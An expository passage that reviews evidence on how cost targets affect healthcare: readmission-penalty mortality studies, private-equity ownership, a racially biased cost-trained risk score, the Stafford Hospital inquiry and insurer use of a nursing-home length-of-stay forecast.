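Part of the remaining difference comes from the baseline. If heart-failure deaths were flat until 2007 and then climbed steadily, most of Wadhera and colleagues' first period falls before the climb. The change from the first period to the second would then understate the trend, and some of the later "acceleration" would be the same climb continuing. Correcting for this would, by a rough calculation, raise the expected increase per period from 0.27 to about 0.36 points. The actual increases were 0.49 and 0.52, so the baseline can explain some of the excess but probably not all.

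The pneumonia results are harder to reconcile. Wadhera and colleagues found almost no rise before the programme, but Khera and colleagues' slope implies a rise of about 0.15 points per 30 months. Using that steeper baseline would shrink Wadhera and colleagues' excess from 0.62 to 0.40, still far from Khera and colleagues' figure. Most of the gap must have another cause, most likely how each team adjusted for changes in the patients.

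The raw share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014, but after Khera and colleagues adjusted for age and recorded illnesses, the rise was only about 0.6 points. The adjustment is right if patients really were sicker. Hospitals were admitting fewer people with heart failure, and those they still admitted may well have been the sickest. But if hospitals had merely started to record more of each patient's illnesses, the adjustment would hide part of a real rise in deaths. The raw monthly rates followed similar patterns to the adjusted ones, so the adjustment is unlikely to have concealed a sharp turn in 2010.

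But hospitals also increasingly coded the most severe pneumonia cases as sepsis or respiratory failure, which should have left a healthier group coded as pneumonia. Wadhera and colleagues point out that this makes it less convincing to explain the extra deaths by patients being sicker than their records showed.

The counting window also affects the result, as it did after 1983. Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission and found no significant excess for any condition after the penalties began, though they did find one for heart failure after the announcement. This count includes deaths in hospital, which had been falling for years. Hospitals may have discharged dying patients sooner, so that more of them died at home without any rise in total deaths. But this shift could explain the faster rise after 2010 only if it sped up when the programme arrived.

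Greater use of hospice care (comfort care for dying people) could have moved deaths in the same way, but excluding hospice patients made little difference to the results. More patients may also have declined life-prolonging treatment, but Medicare's billing records can't show whether they did.

Khera and colleagues found that deaths in hospital from heart failure had been falling by 0.014 points a month, but the fall nearly stopped after the programme was announced, a statistically significant change. Deaths from heart attacks followed the same pattern. Both declines resumed once the penalties started, which would be odd if the programme had caused the slowdown. When the researchers combined deaths in hospital with those in the month after discharge, they found no change linked to the announcement or the start of penalties.

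Huckfeldt and colleagues' comparisons between groups also weaken the case against the programme. Heart-failure readmissions fell by 1.55 points more among Black patients than White patients, relative to earlier trends, yet the rise in deaths was clear only among White patients. If refusing readmissions had caused the deaths, one would expect a clearer rise among Black patients. Deaths among White heart-failure patients rose by 0.71 points above the projection at penalised hospitals and by 0.55 at the others, so the penalty itself made little visible difference. However, the 0.55-point rise could be due to chance, and hospitals that escaped a penalty may have done so by working hard to keep readmissions down.

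The evidence that the programme raised deaths is therefore weakest for heart attacks, where no study found a rise linked to it, and strongest for heart failure. Even the heart failure evidence is uncertain, because all these studies compare death rates in later years with a projection of the earlier trend. A new drug, a bad flu season or a change in who gets admitted can shift death rates away from that projection, just as a penalty can.

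### Patients whom the hospital did not readmit

The published version of *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) tested the programme another way, by comparing hospitals that had different amounts to lose. Gupta found that hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and also reduced deaths from heart attacks. But better care accounted for only about half of the fall in readmissions. The rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

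An earlier version of the study found that hospitals became much less likely to admit returning patients whose readmission could trigger a penalty, but found no such change for other returning patients. Overall, the programme was associated with 5% fewer readmissions and a 3% fall in deaths within 30 days. However, the study found suggestive evidence of harm among the patients affected by the change in admissions.

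If Gupta is right, the average hides both benefit and harm, because patients benefited when their hospital improved their treatment or discharge, but some who returned to the emergency department and were not admitted were harmed. This fits Wadhera and colleagues' finding that the extra deaths occurred mainly among people who had not been readmitted, although terminally ill patients choosing to stay at home could also explain that pattern.

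Hospitals can keep a returning patient for observation instead of admitting her. She may occupy a hospital bed for a day or two, but the hospital bills the stay as outpatient care, and CMS doesn't count it as a readmission. Observation stays and emergency department visits by returning patients increased as readmissions fell. Some of the patients kept for observation presumably needed only a day of monitoring, and observation was the better choice for them. For the rest, the hospital improved its score by classifying the stay as outpatient care.

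Changes in coding lowered the measured readmission rate without changing where patients were treated. Around 2011, a new electronic claims format let hospitals list more diagnoses. Patients appeared sicker in the claims, so the rate CMS expected rose and the adjusted readmission rate fell. Ziedan and Kaestner cite research that found the coding change explained much of the decline in adjusted readmissions after 2011.

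Coding of other illnesses cannot explain all of the decline in readmissions, because the raw rates, which coding does not affect, fell as well. Khera and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2014 the share of patients readmitted within 30 days dropped from 18.9% to 16.0% after a heart attack, from 23.0% to 21.4% after heart failure and from 17.4% to 16.5% after pneumonia. Observation stays may have contributed to those drops.

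Ziedan and Kaestner doubt that the penalties had much effect. They show that readmissions at penalised and unpenalised hospitals had followed different trends since 2008, before the law existed, so the gap between the two groups after 2012 doesn't measure the penalty's effect. They raise a similar objection to Gupta's study, which assumes that readmissions at hospitals with high and low past rates would otherwise have moved in parallel. They also find the usual estimates implausibly large. If 27% of readmissions are preventable, a hospital that cut its readmissions by 10% would have prevented 37% of its preventable readmissions, yet trials have not identified any single measure that reliably prevents them.

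Ziedan and Kaestner's own test uses the shape of the penalty, which is zero up to the expected readmission rate and rises steadily above it. If the penalty changes behaviour, readmissions should start to respond at exactly that point. They found little response. This approach avoids the problem of diverging trends, but it compares hospitals close to the threshold, and a hospital just below it has almost as much reason to worry as one just above. The test would therefore miss the effect if every hospital reacted to the threat of a penalty.

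Some evidence suggests that hospitals did react. In *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, Gupta, David and Kim studied a large company that provides nursing care at home. The company gave more care to heart patients who came from hospitals at greater risk of a penalty, but the extra care did not seem to reduce readmissions.

The programme may have barely changed how often hospitals readmitted patients. If so, it is unlikely to have caused thousands of deaths by keeping patients out of hospital. It could still have done harm by diverting staff and money from other work, but nobody has measured that directly.

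### When the owner's target is profit

Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. They have bought many American nursing homes and hospitals. Wages are the largest expense in both, and a new owner can cut staff faster than it can change most other things.

An owner can increase profit by cutting costs or raising revenue. Under a fixed price, an owner who cuts costs is doing what a cost target rewards. But an owner can also raise revenue by billing for more services or attracting patients who have generous insurance, and both increase what somebody else pays. Evidence on private equity can therefore show what happens when managers have strong reasons to economise on care, but not what a payer would achieve by targeting total spending.

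The best-known study of nursing homes is *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024). It covers older people who had short stays paid for by Medicare, often after leaving hospital. It compares the same homes before and after private-equity firms bought them, with other homes as controls.

That alone would not have been enough, because after a purchase, homes took in people at lower risk of dying, which would make the new owners look better than they were. To correct for this, the researchers compared patients by how close they lived to a private-equity home. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, so those who live near a private-equity home are more likely to end up in one. This comparison gives an estimate that doesn't depend on which patients a home accepted.

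By this method, going to a private-equity home raised the risk of death during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. An earlier version of the study estimated the increase at 10%, or about 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Patients' mobility got worse, and homes complied less well with care standards. Hours worked by nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, feeding and lifting, fell by about 3%. But public spending per patient rose by 11%, and more of the homes' money went on rent, interest and fees to the owners.

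This is the clearest example of the difference between profit and cost. The homes spent less on nursing assistants, but the public paid more and patients did worse. A cost target for the whole episode of care would at least have discouraged the increase in spending.

The most important objection is to the distance method, which assumes that living near a home owned by private equity affects a patient's survival only by changing which home she chooses. If firms buy homes in areas where old people's health is getting worse for other reasons, the estimate will be too high. The estimate also applies only to people whose choice depended on distance. Someone whose family would have picked the same home from twenty miles away might fare differently, and Gupta, Howell and colleagues conclude that the harm falls on a subset of patients.

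### Private equity in hospitals

In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity Acquisition*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) used Medicare claims from 2009 to 2019 to compare 51 hospitals that private-equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals that they had not. After a purchase, complications that patients acquired in hospital rose by 25% relative to the other hospitals. Falls rose by 27%, and bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein) rose by 38%, even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer central lines.

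The absolute increase was small, at 4.6 more complications per 10,000 stays. Falls and line infections are still informative because both depend heavily on whether nurses have time to answer calls or clean lines properly. The study didn't measure staffing, so a link between staffing and the increase is only a plausible guess.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly at the purchased hospitals, which seems to contradict the other findings, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals' patients had also become a little younger and were less likely to be poor, and more of them were being transferred elsewhere. As with the fixed price in 1983, counting only deaths in hospital made a hospital look safer when more patients had left.

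A later study by the same group did look at staffing. In *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition*, Kannan, Song and colleagues (2025) found that salary spending at acquired hospitals fell by 18% in emergency departments and 16% in intensive care, relative to similar hospitals. Deaths among Medicare patients in the emergency department rose by 7 per 10,000 visits, or about 13%. Emergency patients seldom choose their hospital, so the new owners are less likely to have attracted a different kind of patient, but the hospitals could still have changed which cases they kept or transferred.

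Neither study can fully rule out that these hospitals would have declined anyway. Investors do not pick hospitals at random, and one that needs a buyer may already be short of money. The researchers matched each purchased hospital with similar ones and compared changes over time, which helps only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the purchases. Some of the purchased hospitals might also have closed without a buyer, and closed hospitals do not appear in the comparison.

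Other studies of hospitals found no harm or even some benefit. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.4 percentage points more at hospitals bought by private equity firms than at others. Mortality from the other conditions studied, including stroke and pneumonia, did not change. These findings and those of Kannan and colleagues could both be right, because Cerullo and Yang's team measured survival from a few serious illnesses while Kannan's measured complications across all stays. A hospital may protect its heart unit, which brings in money, while economising on general wards.

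In *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (2025), Gao, Kim and Sevilir found that total employment fell after private-equity firms bought hospitals, but the number of doctors, nurses and pharmacists eventually rose, and hospitals spent a smaller share of their wage bill on administrators. Hospitals bought by private equity also did no worse on mortality or patient satisfaction than those bought by others. Any takeover is disruptive, so some of the effects that researchers attribute to private equity may come from the change of owner.

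The effect of private-equity ownership on nursing home staffing seems to vary with competition. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2020) found that private-equity owners increased staffing in homes with many competitors and reduced it in homes with few. Medicare publishes staffing ratings for nursing homes, so an owner who cuts nurses in a crowded market risks losing patients to a competitor.

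## Audits of algorithms trained to predict cost

A cost figure can misdirect care even when nobody is trying to spend less, if a health system uses it to decide which patients need more help. Many US health systems have done this with commercial software. In 2019, researchers with unusually complete data on one product checked which patients it selected.

### How a cost score picks patients

High-risk care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems want to fill them with people who will benefit. They can't observe the benefit, because nobody knows how a patient would have done without the programme. They therefore assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and buy a score that predicts need.

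The developer of such a score has to choose a label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score whose label was a patient's total medical spending in a year. The model predicted this from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, and did not use race. The paper did not name the product, but the trade publication ICD10monitor identified it as Optum's Impact Pro in *A Tyranny of Algorithms*. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

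Spending was a reasonable choice of label because insurers already had the figures and sicker people usually cost more. Health systems also wanted the programmes to save money, and patients with the largest future bills seemed to offer the largest savings. Others in the industry took the same view. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used risk scores in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

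The score predicts cost but does not lower it. It is also used to offer patients extra help, whereas some insurers use algorithms to limit coverage. But the score is risky for the same reason as a cost target, because cost can differ from need. A patient who has gone without useful care has low bills, so he gets a low score and the programme passes him over. His low bills are then used to calculate the following year's score.

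### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a new score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

To measure need, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions in the year whose spending the score predicted. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes, and more severe kidney disease and anaemia. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference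 in mortality, and the gap in diabetes a 30% difference.

The researchers then simulated a programme without this disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation that produced the 46.5% figure used the illnesses that patients actually had in the year ahead, which no score can know in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sick White patient below the cut-off never took a healthier patient's place. For both reasons, 46.5% is not an estimate of the share that a good score would select.

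Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

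### A check that found nothing wrong

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the score and Y is the outcome. When Y is spending, this score came close. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the score against its own label would have passed it. When Y is the number of chronic conditions, the same test fails.

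The two results are compatible because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients' average total cost was still higher ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. At the same level of illness, they had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

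Even insured patients can face barriers to seeing a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. They also cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

### Changing the label

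Label choice bias is error caused by predicting a proxy, such as cost, instead of the wanted quantity, such as need. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide quoted in Manski's *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2022), Obermeyer and several co-authors report that this bias is far more common than the other problem they look for, in which an algorithm has the right target but predicts it badly for underserved groups.

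To see how much the label mattered at the hospital, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of emergency and hospital spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
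| Emergency and hospital spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The top group selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 41% more of the illness and 27% less of the spending than the top group selected by the model trained on total spending. Its share of Black patients was also nearly twice as high. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at general accuracy might have considered them interchangeable.

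The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This largely answers the concern that the original finding came from a single hospital. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's data, predictors and training process, but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. (A summary from Chicago Booth, one researcher's business school, gives 86%, but the paper's counts give 84%.) The new score ranked patients more fairly by illness, but the test didn't measure whether the programme would have made them healthier.

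Removing race from the predictors had not prevented the disparity, because the disparity came from the label. The *Playbook* advises developers to focus on what an algorithm predicts rather than on which predictors it uses. Manski goes further and defends the use of race in predicting illness. He argues that when doctors predict the right outcome accurately and act in their patients' interest, an extra predictor can improve their decisions but never worsen them.

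### Why more predictors can make selection worse

That argument fails when the label is wrong. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future spending. They used a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. The complex model used 150 predictors, which were all the information in the data that a health system would have when it enrolled patients. The simple model used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending, age, sex and race.

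Zanger-Tishler and colleagues counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size they tried, up to about 20,000 places, the simple model selected more high-need patients than the complex one. It also selected more Black patients. The paper plots these differences but does not give the numbers. The released data cover 48,784 patient-years (one patient's record for one year), so a programme for the top 3% would have about 1,460 places, far fewer than most of the programme sizes plotted.

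Giving a model trained on cost more information can make it worse at estimating need, as an invented example shows. In the example, a patient's need is the dollars of care she ought to receive next year. Among patients with the same recorded illnesses, each extra $1,000 of spending last year goes with $600 more spending next year, because people who live near specialists keep seeing them, but with only $200 more need. A model that uses past spending predicts $600 more for each extra $1,000, which overestimates the difference in need by $400. A model that leaves past spending out predicts no difference, which underestimates it by only $200.

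When the prediction is linear in the extra predictor, the theorem that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove reduces to a short formula:

increase in squared error = v × c × (c − 2d).

Here c is how steeply cost rises with the predictor, d is how steeply need rises with it, and v is how much the predictor varies among patients who are otherwise alike. In the example, c is 0.6 and d is 0.2, so the increase is positive and the model does better without past spending. If c is positive, including the predictor makes the model worse whenever d is less than half of c.

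The predictor is certain to do harm if cost rises with it while need falls, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example from policing. People in a heavily policed neighbourhood can build up a given arrest record with fewer offences. Compared with people elsewhere who have the same record, they may therefore be less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested. Something similar could happen with diagnoses. If two patients have the same recorded illnesses but one rarely sees a doctor, she may well be the sicker, because her doctors have had fewer chances to find anything. Her low past spending correctly predicts low future spending, but it is a misleading measure of her need.

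Cost is a systematically biased label for need because it also depends on access to care. Past spending reflects access too, so a model that uses it as a predictor can reproduce the bias. Adding predictors would still improve estimates of need if cost differed from need only by independent noise, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

Deciding which predictors to drop requires some knowledge of how they relate to need. Isley, Gaebler and Goel point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the 2024 paper offered no method for choosing which to drop. Their method uses only features that experts consider relevant, but they tested it on applications to a master's programme, not on patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample and using the results to compare sets of predictors. This resembles Liu and colleagues'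 proposal to follow up a sample of cases before optimising a proxy. If a health system already has data on illness for everyone, it can fix the problem more directly by changing the label from cost to illness.

### Diagnoses are a proxy too

No measure of need is perfect, and a count of chronic conditions includes only the illnesses a doctor has found and recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis, caused by poor care or barriers to access, among the known faults of medical data. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) describes a large study of laboratory tests in which information about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology. The records reflected people's care as well as their illness, as in Thomas and Uminsky's stroke example.

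This objection weakens the repair more than the audit. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the count understates how sick those patients are, and the true gap at equal scores is wider than 26.3%. The test results also support the audit, because a high reading does not depend on a diagnosis. But a blood test covers only the patients whose doctors ordered it, so if doctors tested Black patients only when they already seemed ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. Blood pressure is less prone to this problem, because clinics measure it at most visits.

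A score trained on diagnoses will still miss some of the people a cost score misses. Someone who has not seen a doctor for years has no bills or diagnoses, and will probably get a low score either way. A simple count of diagnoses also gives well-controlled thyroid disease the same weight as heart failure.

Neither label measures how much the programme would help a patient. A patient with six conditions and an attentive family may gain less from a nurse's calls than a patient with two conditions who lives alone. A health system could learn more about this by assigning some places in the programme at random and comparing the results.

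### When the aim is to save money

Total spending is a poor label even for a health system that runs the programme to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put patients in hospital, while spending on primary care and help at home rises. A health system that wants savings should therefore look for patients whose costs are avoidable. The top group chosen by the model trained on emergency and hospital spending accounted for 21.5% of that spending, against 18.7% for the model trained on total spending. The first model's top group was also sicker and included more Black patients.

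That label is also imperfect, because a nurse cannot prevent every admission. The model trained on it captured more of the hospital spending than the model trained on chronic conditions (21.5% against 18.2%) but less of the illness (13.0% against 14.8%), so there is still a choice between saving money and reaching the sickest patients.

Spending makes more sense as the thing to predict when the prediction is used to set payments. Medicare uses a risk-adjustment formula to set what it pays private health plans for each member, and the payment has to cover what the plan will spend. Even so, a formula fitted to past spending can carry forward low spending on some groups. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two alternative formulas that aim for fairer spending across racial and ethnic groups, and reports that such a change need not make the predictions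 worse overall.

### Audits since 2019

More recent audits have reused data from the same hospital. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) tested whether a general measure of dataset bias could identify a bad label in advance. Among high-risk patients, the measure showed a clear difference between Black and White patients when the label was total cost (0.47, confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). When the label was chronic conditions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so the better label did not remove every disparity.

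Modenesi, Chen and colleagues found in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (November 2026) that the cost score also understated illness among the sickest White patients. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and compared it with the number on record. On average the two agreed almost exactly, at 1.35 and 1.36. But in the third of patient-years with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low, and in four healthier groups it was 0.19 to 0.72 too high. For the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, the predicted number was 4.3 and the number on record was 7.7. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, they detected no such error in any group.

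The underpredicted third contained 49% of Black patients' patient-years and 33% of White patients'. Within that third, the score still understated illness more for Black patients than for White patients. Because a programme selects patients by rank, these errors may exaggerate how many people would lose a place. A prediction of 4.3 conditions is more than three times the average, so many of the sickest patients would probably still qualify.

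The STANDING Together recommendations, published in December 2024 as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, call for documentation that flags labels at high risk of bias, including those based on proxies. Their example is the use of health-care cost to estimate health-care need.

It is less clear what vendors have done. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were working with the manufacturer to use better labels in a future version of its score. The later audits cannot show whether that happened, because they use records from 2013 to 2015. A health system that buys a score can test it without seeing the vendor's code. Modenesi and colleagues' method needs only the predictions and the patients' characteristics and outcomes, though the health system must choose an outcome other than cost.

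## Inquiries, lawsuits and released records

Researchers who run payment trials or audit algorithms can measure what happened to patients, but they seldom learn what managers and staff knew at the time. A public inquiry can call managers to give evidence, a court can make a company hand over internal documents, and freedom-of-information laws can force an agency to release a contract. This evidence helps trace how a cost target led to worse care, because it covers who set the target, how staff tried to meet it and who warned that something was wrong.

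Inquiries and lawsuits are weak evidence of how often cost targets harm patients. Governments hold inquiries into hospitals that have already failed badly, and patients sue when care is refused, so this evidence leaves out approved care and hospitals that saved as much without hurting anyone. An inquiry also has no control group, so the people running it have to judge how patients would have fared without the target.

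### How Stafford Hospital saved £10 million

Mid Staffordshire was a National Health Service trust, a public body that ran a hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands, and a smaller one nearby. In 2006–07 its board set out to save £10 million, about 8% of turnover. The trust cut more than 150 posts, including nursing posts. The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated the quality of English hospitals, concluded in a 2009 report that the trust had cut staff without properly considering the effect on patients.

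The board also wanted the trust to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence from the government. The savings helped because the trust had to convince a regulator, Monitor, that its finances were sound. Monitor approved the application in February 2008. The next month, the Healthcare Commission began investigating the trust's high death rate among emergency patients.

The barrister Robert Francis then led two inquiries, which reported in 2010 and 2013. More than 900 patients and relatives contacted the first inquiry. Witnesses described patients who lay in soiled sheets for long periods, could not reach their water, or went without food because nobody helped them to eat. In the emergency department, receptionists with no medical training decided how urgently new arrivals needed care.

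Very little of this would have shown up as a cost. A thirsty patient may need a drip, and one who falls on the way to the toilet may need an operation, but humiliation and untreated pain cost a hospital nothing. Relatives who came in to wash and feed patients even did some of the missing nurses' work.

Meanwhile, some of the trust's performance figures looked acceptable, partly because of what staff did to meet a waiting-time target. English hospitals had to deal with 98% of emergency patients within four hours. The Healthcare Commission found that doctors left seriously ill patients to see people with minor complaints who were about to exceed the limit. This was worse than the gaming in New Zealand because it took doctors away from the sickest patients. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the department, also told the public inquiry that senior nurses had instructed staff to falsify waiting times.

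Staff knew that care was poor, and some complained. A 2008 review of nurse staffing found that the trust was about 120 nurses short. A doctor who had worked in the emergency department told Francis that after long enough in such a place "you become immune to the sound of pain". Ellis and McGuire expected hospitals on fixed prices to get rid of doctors who put patients first. At Stafford, some of the staff who stayed also seem to have come to care less.

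Francis attributed the failure partly to the board's concentration on waiting-time targets, balanced books and foundation status. These pressures don't fully explain it, because inspectors had raised concerns about nurse staffing as early as 2002, well before the £10 million target. Many other trusts were also cutting costs and applying for foundation status, and most of them did not become notorious. After the second report, a government review examined 14 other trusts with persistently high death rates, and regulators placed 11 of them under special measures. Stafford was therefore not the only hospital with serious problems. But because the reviewers chose those 14 trusts for their death rates, the findings can't show how common such problems were or how many of them began with a savings target.

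### How many patients died

Newspapers often reported that poor care at Stafford had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. The range came from a draft of the Healthcare Commission's report, and the Commission left it out of the published version. It rested on the hospital standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths.

In 2007 the information company Dr Foster published a mortality ratio of 127 for Mid Staffordshire, meaning that 27% more patients died than expected. Statisticians calculate expected deaths from national death rates for patients with similar recorded characteristics, such as age and diagnosis.

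The trust's managers blamed the way their clerks recorded diagnoses. The Healthcare Commission criticised them for relying on this convenient explanation, but coding can change the ratio a great deal. If a hospital treats its patients the same way but records more of their other illnesses, and expected deaths rise from 100 to 115, then 127 actual deaths give a ratio of 110 instead of 127.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) examined four hospital trusts in the region, including Mid Staffordshire. It found that some of the recorded characteristics did not predict death equally well at every hospital, so adjusting for them could add bias instead of removing it. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), doctors reviewed the records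 of 3,400 patients who died at 34 English trusts. About 3.6% of the deaths were probably avoidable, and trusts with high mortality ratios did not have a significantly higher share of avoidable deaths.

Francis decided that nobody could safely turn the ratio into a number of deaths caused by bad care, but that doesn't mean there were none. Gillian Astbury, who had diabetes, died at Stafford in 2007 after nurses failed to give her insulin, and the trust later pleaded guilty to a safety offence over her death. The high ratio was a good reason to investigate, but the evidence for the appalling care that investigators found comes from witnesses and patients' records and doesn't depend on the ratio.

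### A forecast that staff had to meet

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, went to a nursing home to recover from a shattered shoulder. A computer program predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the seventeenth day her insurer stopped paying, although she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for about three more weeks of care. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her case in *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation for the health news site STAT.

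The program, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need post-acute care by comparing her with about six million earlier patients in a database. Its developer, naviHealth, sold its services to several insurers, including Walter's. UnitedHealth Group, which is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage plans, bought naviHealth in 2020. Medicare pays these private plans a fixed amount per member, so they save money when patients spend fewer days in nursing homes.

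Such a forecast can give a family some idea of when to have a bed ready downstairs, and can alert a nursing home to a patient who is recovering unusually slowly. But Ross and Herman reported later in 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep nursing-home stays close to the forecast. The target was to be within 3% of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Employees who missed it risked discipline or dismissal.

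For a patient like Walter, 1% is about four hours. No forecast of recovery from a broken shoulder is that accurate. If managers averaged the target over many patients, a case manager could let one patient stay an extra week only if others left sooner than the program predicted. Either way, her job depended on keeping stays close to the forecast, and not on whether the patient could use the toilet.

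Using nH Predict's forecasts as targets also makes them look more accurate than they are when they are checked only against the lengths of later stays. When an insurer stops paying on the predicted day, most patients leave at about that time, so the recorded stay matches the prediction. The same problem arose with cost scores, since a patient who gets little care goes on to have low bills.

### What the Senate found

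The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and its Democratic majority published the findings in *Refusal of Recovery* in October 2024. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The 2022 rate was about three times the company's overall denial rate. Its denial rate for nursing homes was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

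These figures count requests to begin a type of care, so they do not measure the effect of nH Predict, whose forecast mattered most once a patient was already in a nursing home and the insurer had to decide when to stop paying. The year 2020 is also a poor baseline because insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, though that can't explain the rise in nursing-home denials since 2019. The documents do show that refusals rose steeply while the company was changing how it reviewed post-acute care. They also record that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model either to correct its mistakes early or to find refusals that nobody would contest.

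UnitedHealth replied that the subcommittee had misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. It says that nH Predict is a guide for families and carers and does not make coverage decisions, and that the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria. This may be true of the formal procedure, in which a doctor signs each denial, but it does not address the reports about staff targets. A case manager who has to hit a forecast will affect which patients the doctor reviews and when.

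A better argument for the company comes from the trials of bundled payment, which found that hospitals could send far fewer patients to facilities without more deaths or readmissions. Some of the stays that UnitedHealthcare refused were therefore probably unnecessary. But those hospitals had to pay for readmissions, and their staff had examined the patients. The subcommittee did not follow the patients whom UnitedHealthcare refused, and without their outcomes nobody can tell how much of the refused care was waste.

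### Why so few patients appeal

Critics often point to appeals as proof that insurers refuse necessary care. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that patients and doctors win more than 75% of appeals across Medicare Advantage, but 82% of people do not appeal. Terzo (2026) cites similar figures for 2024 in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, with four in five appeals succeeding and nine in ten denials never appealed.

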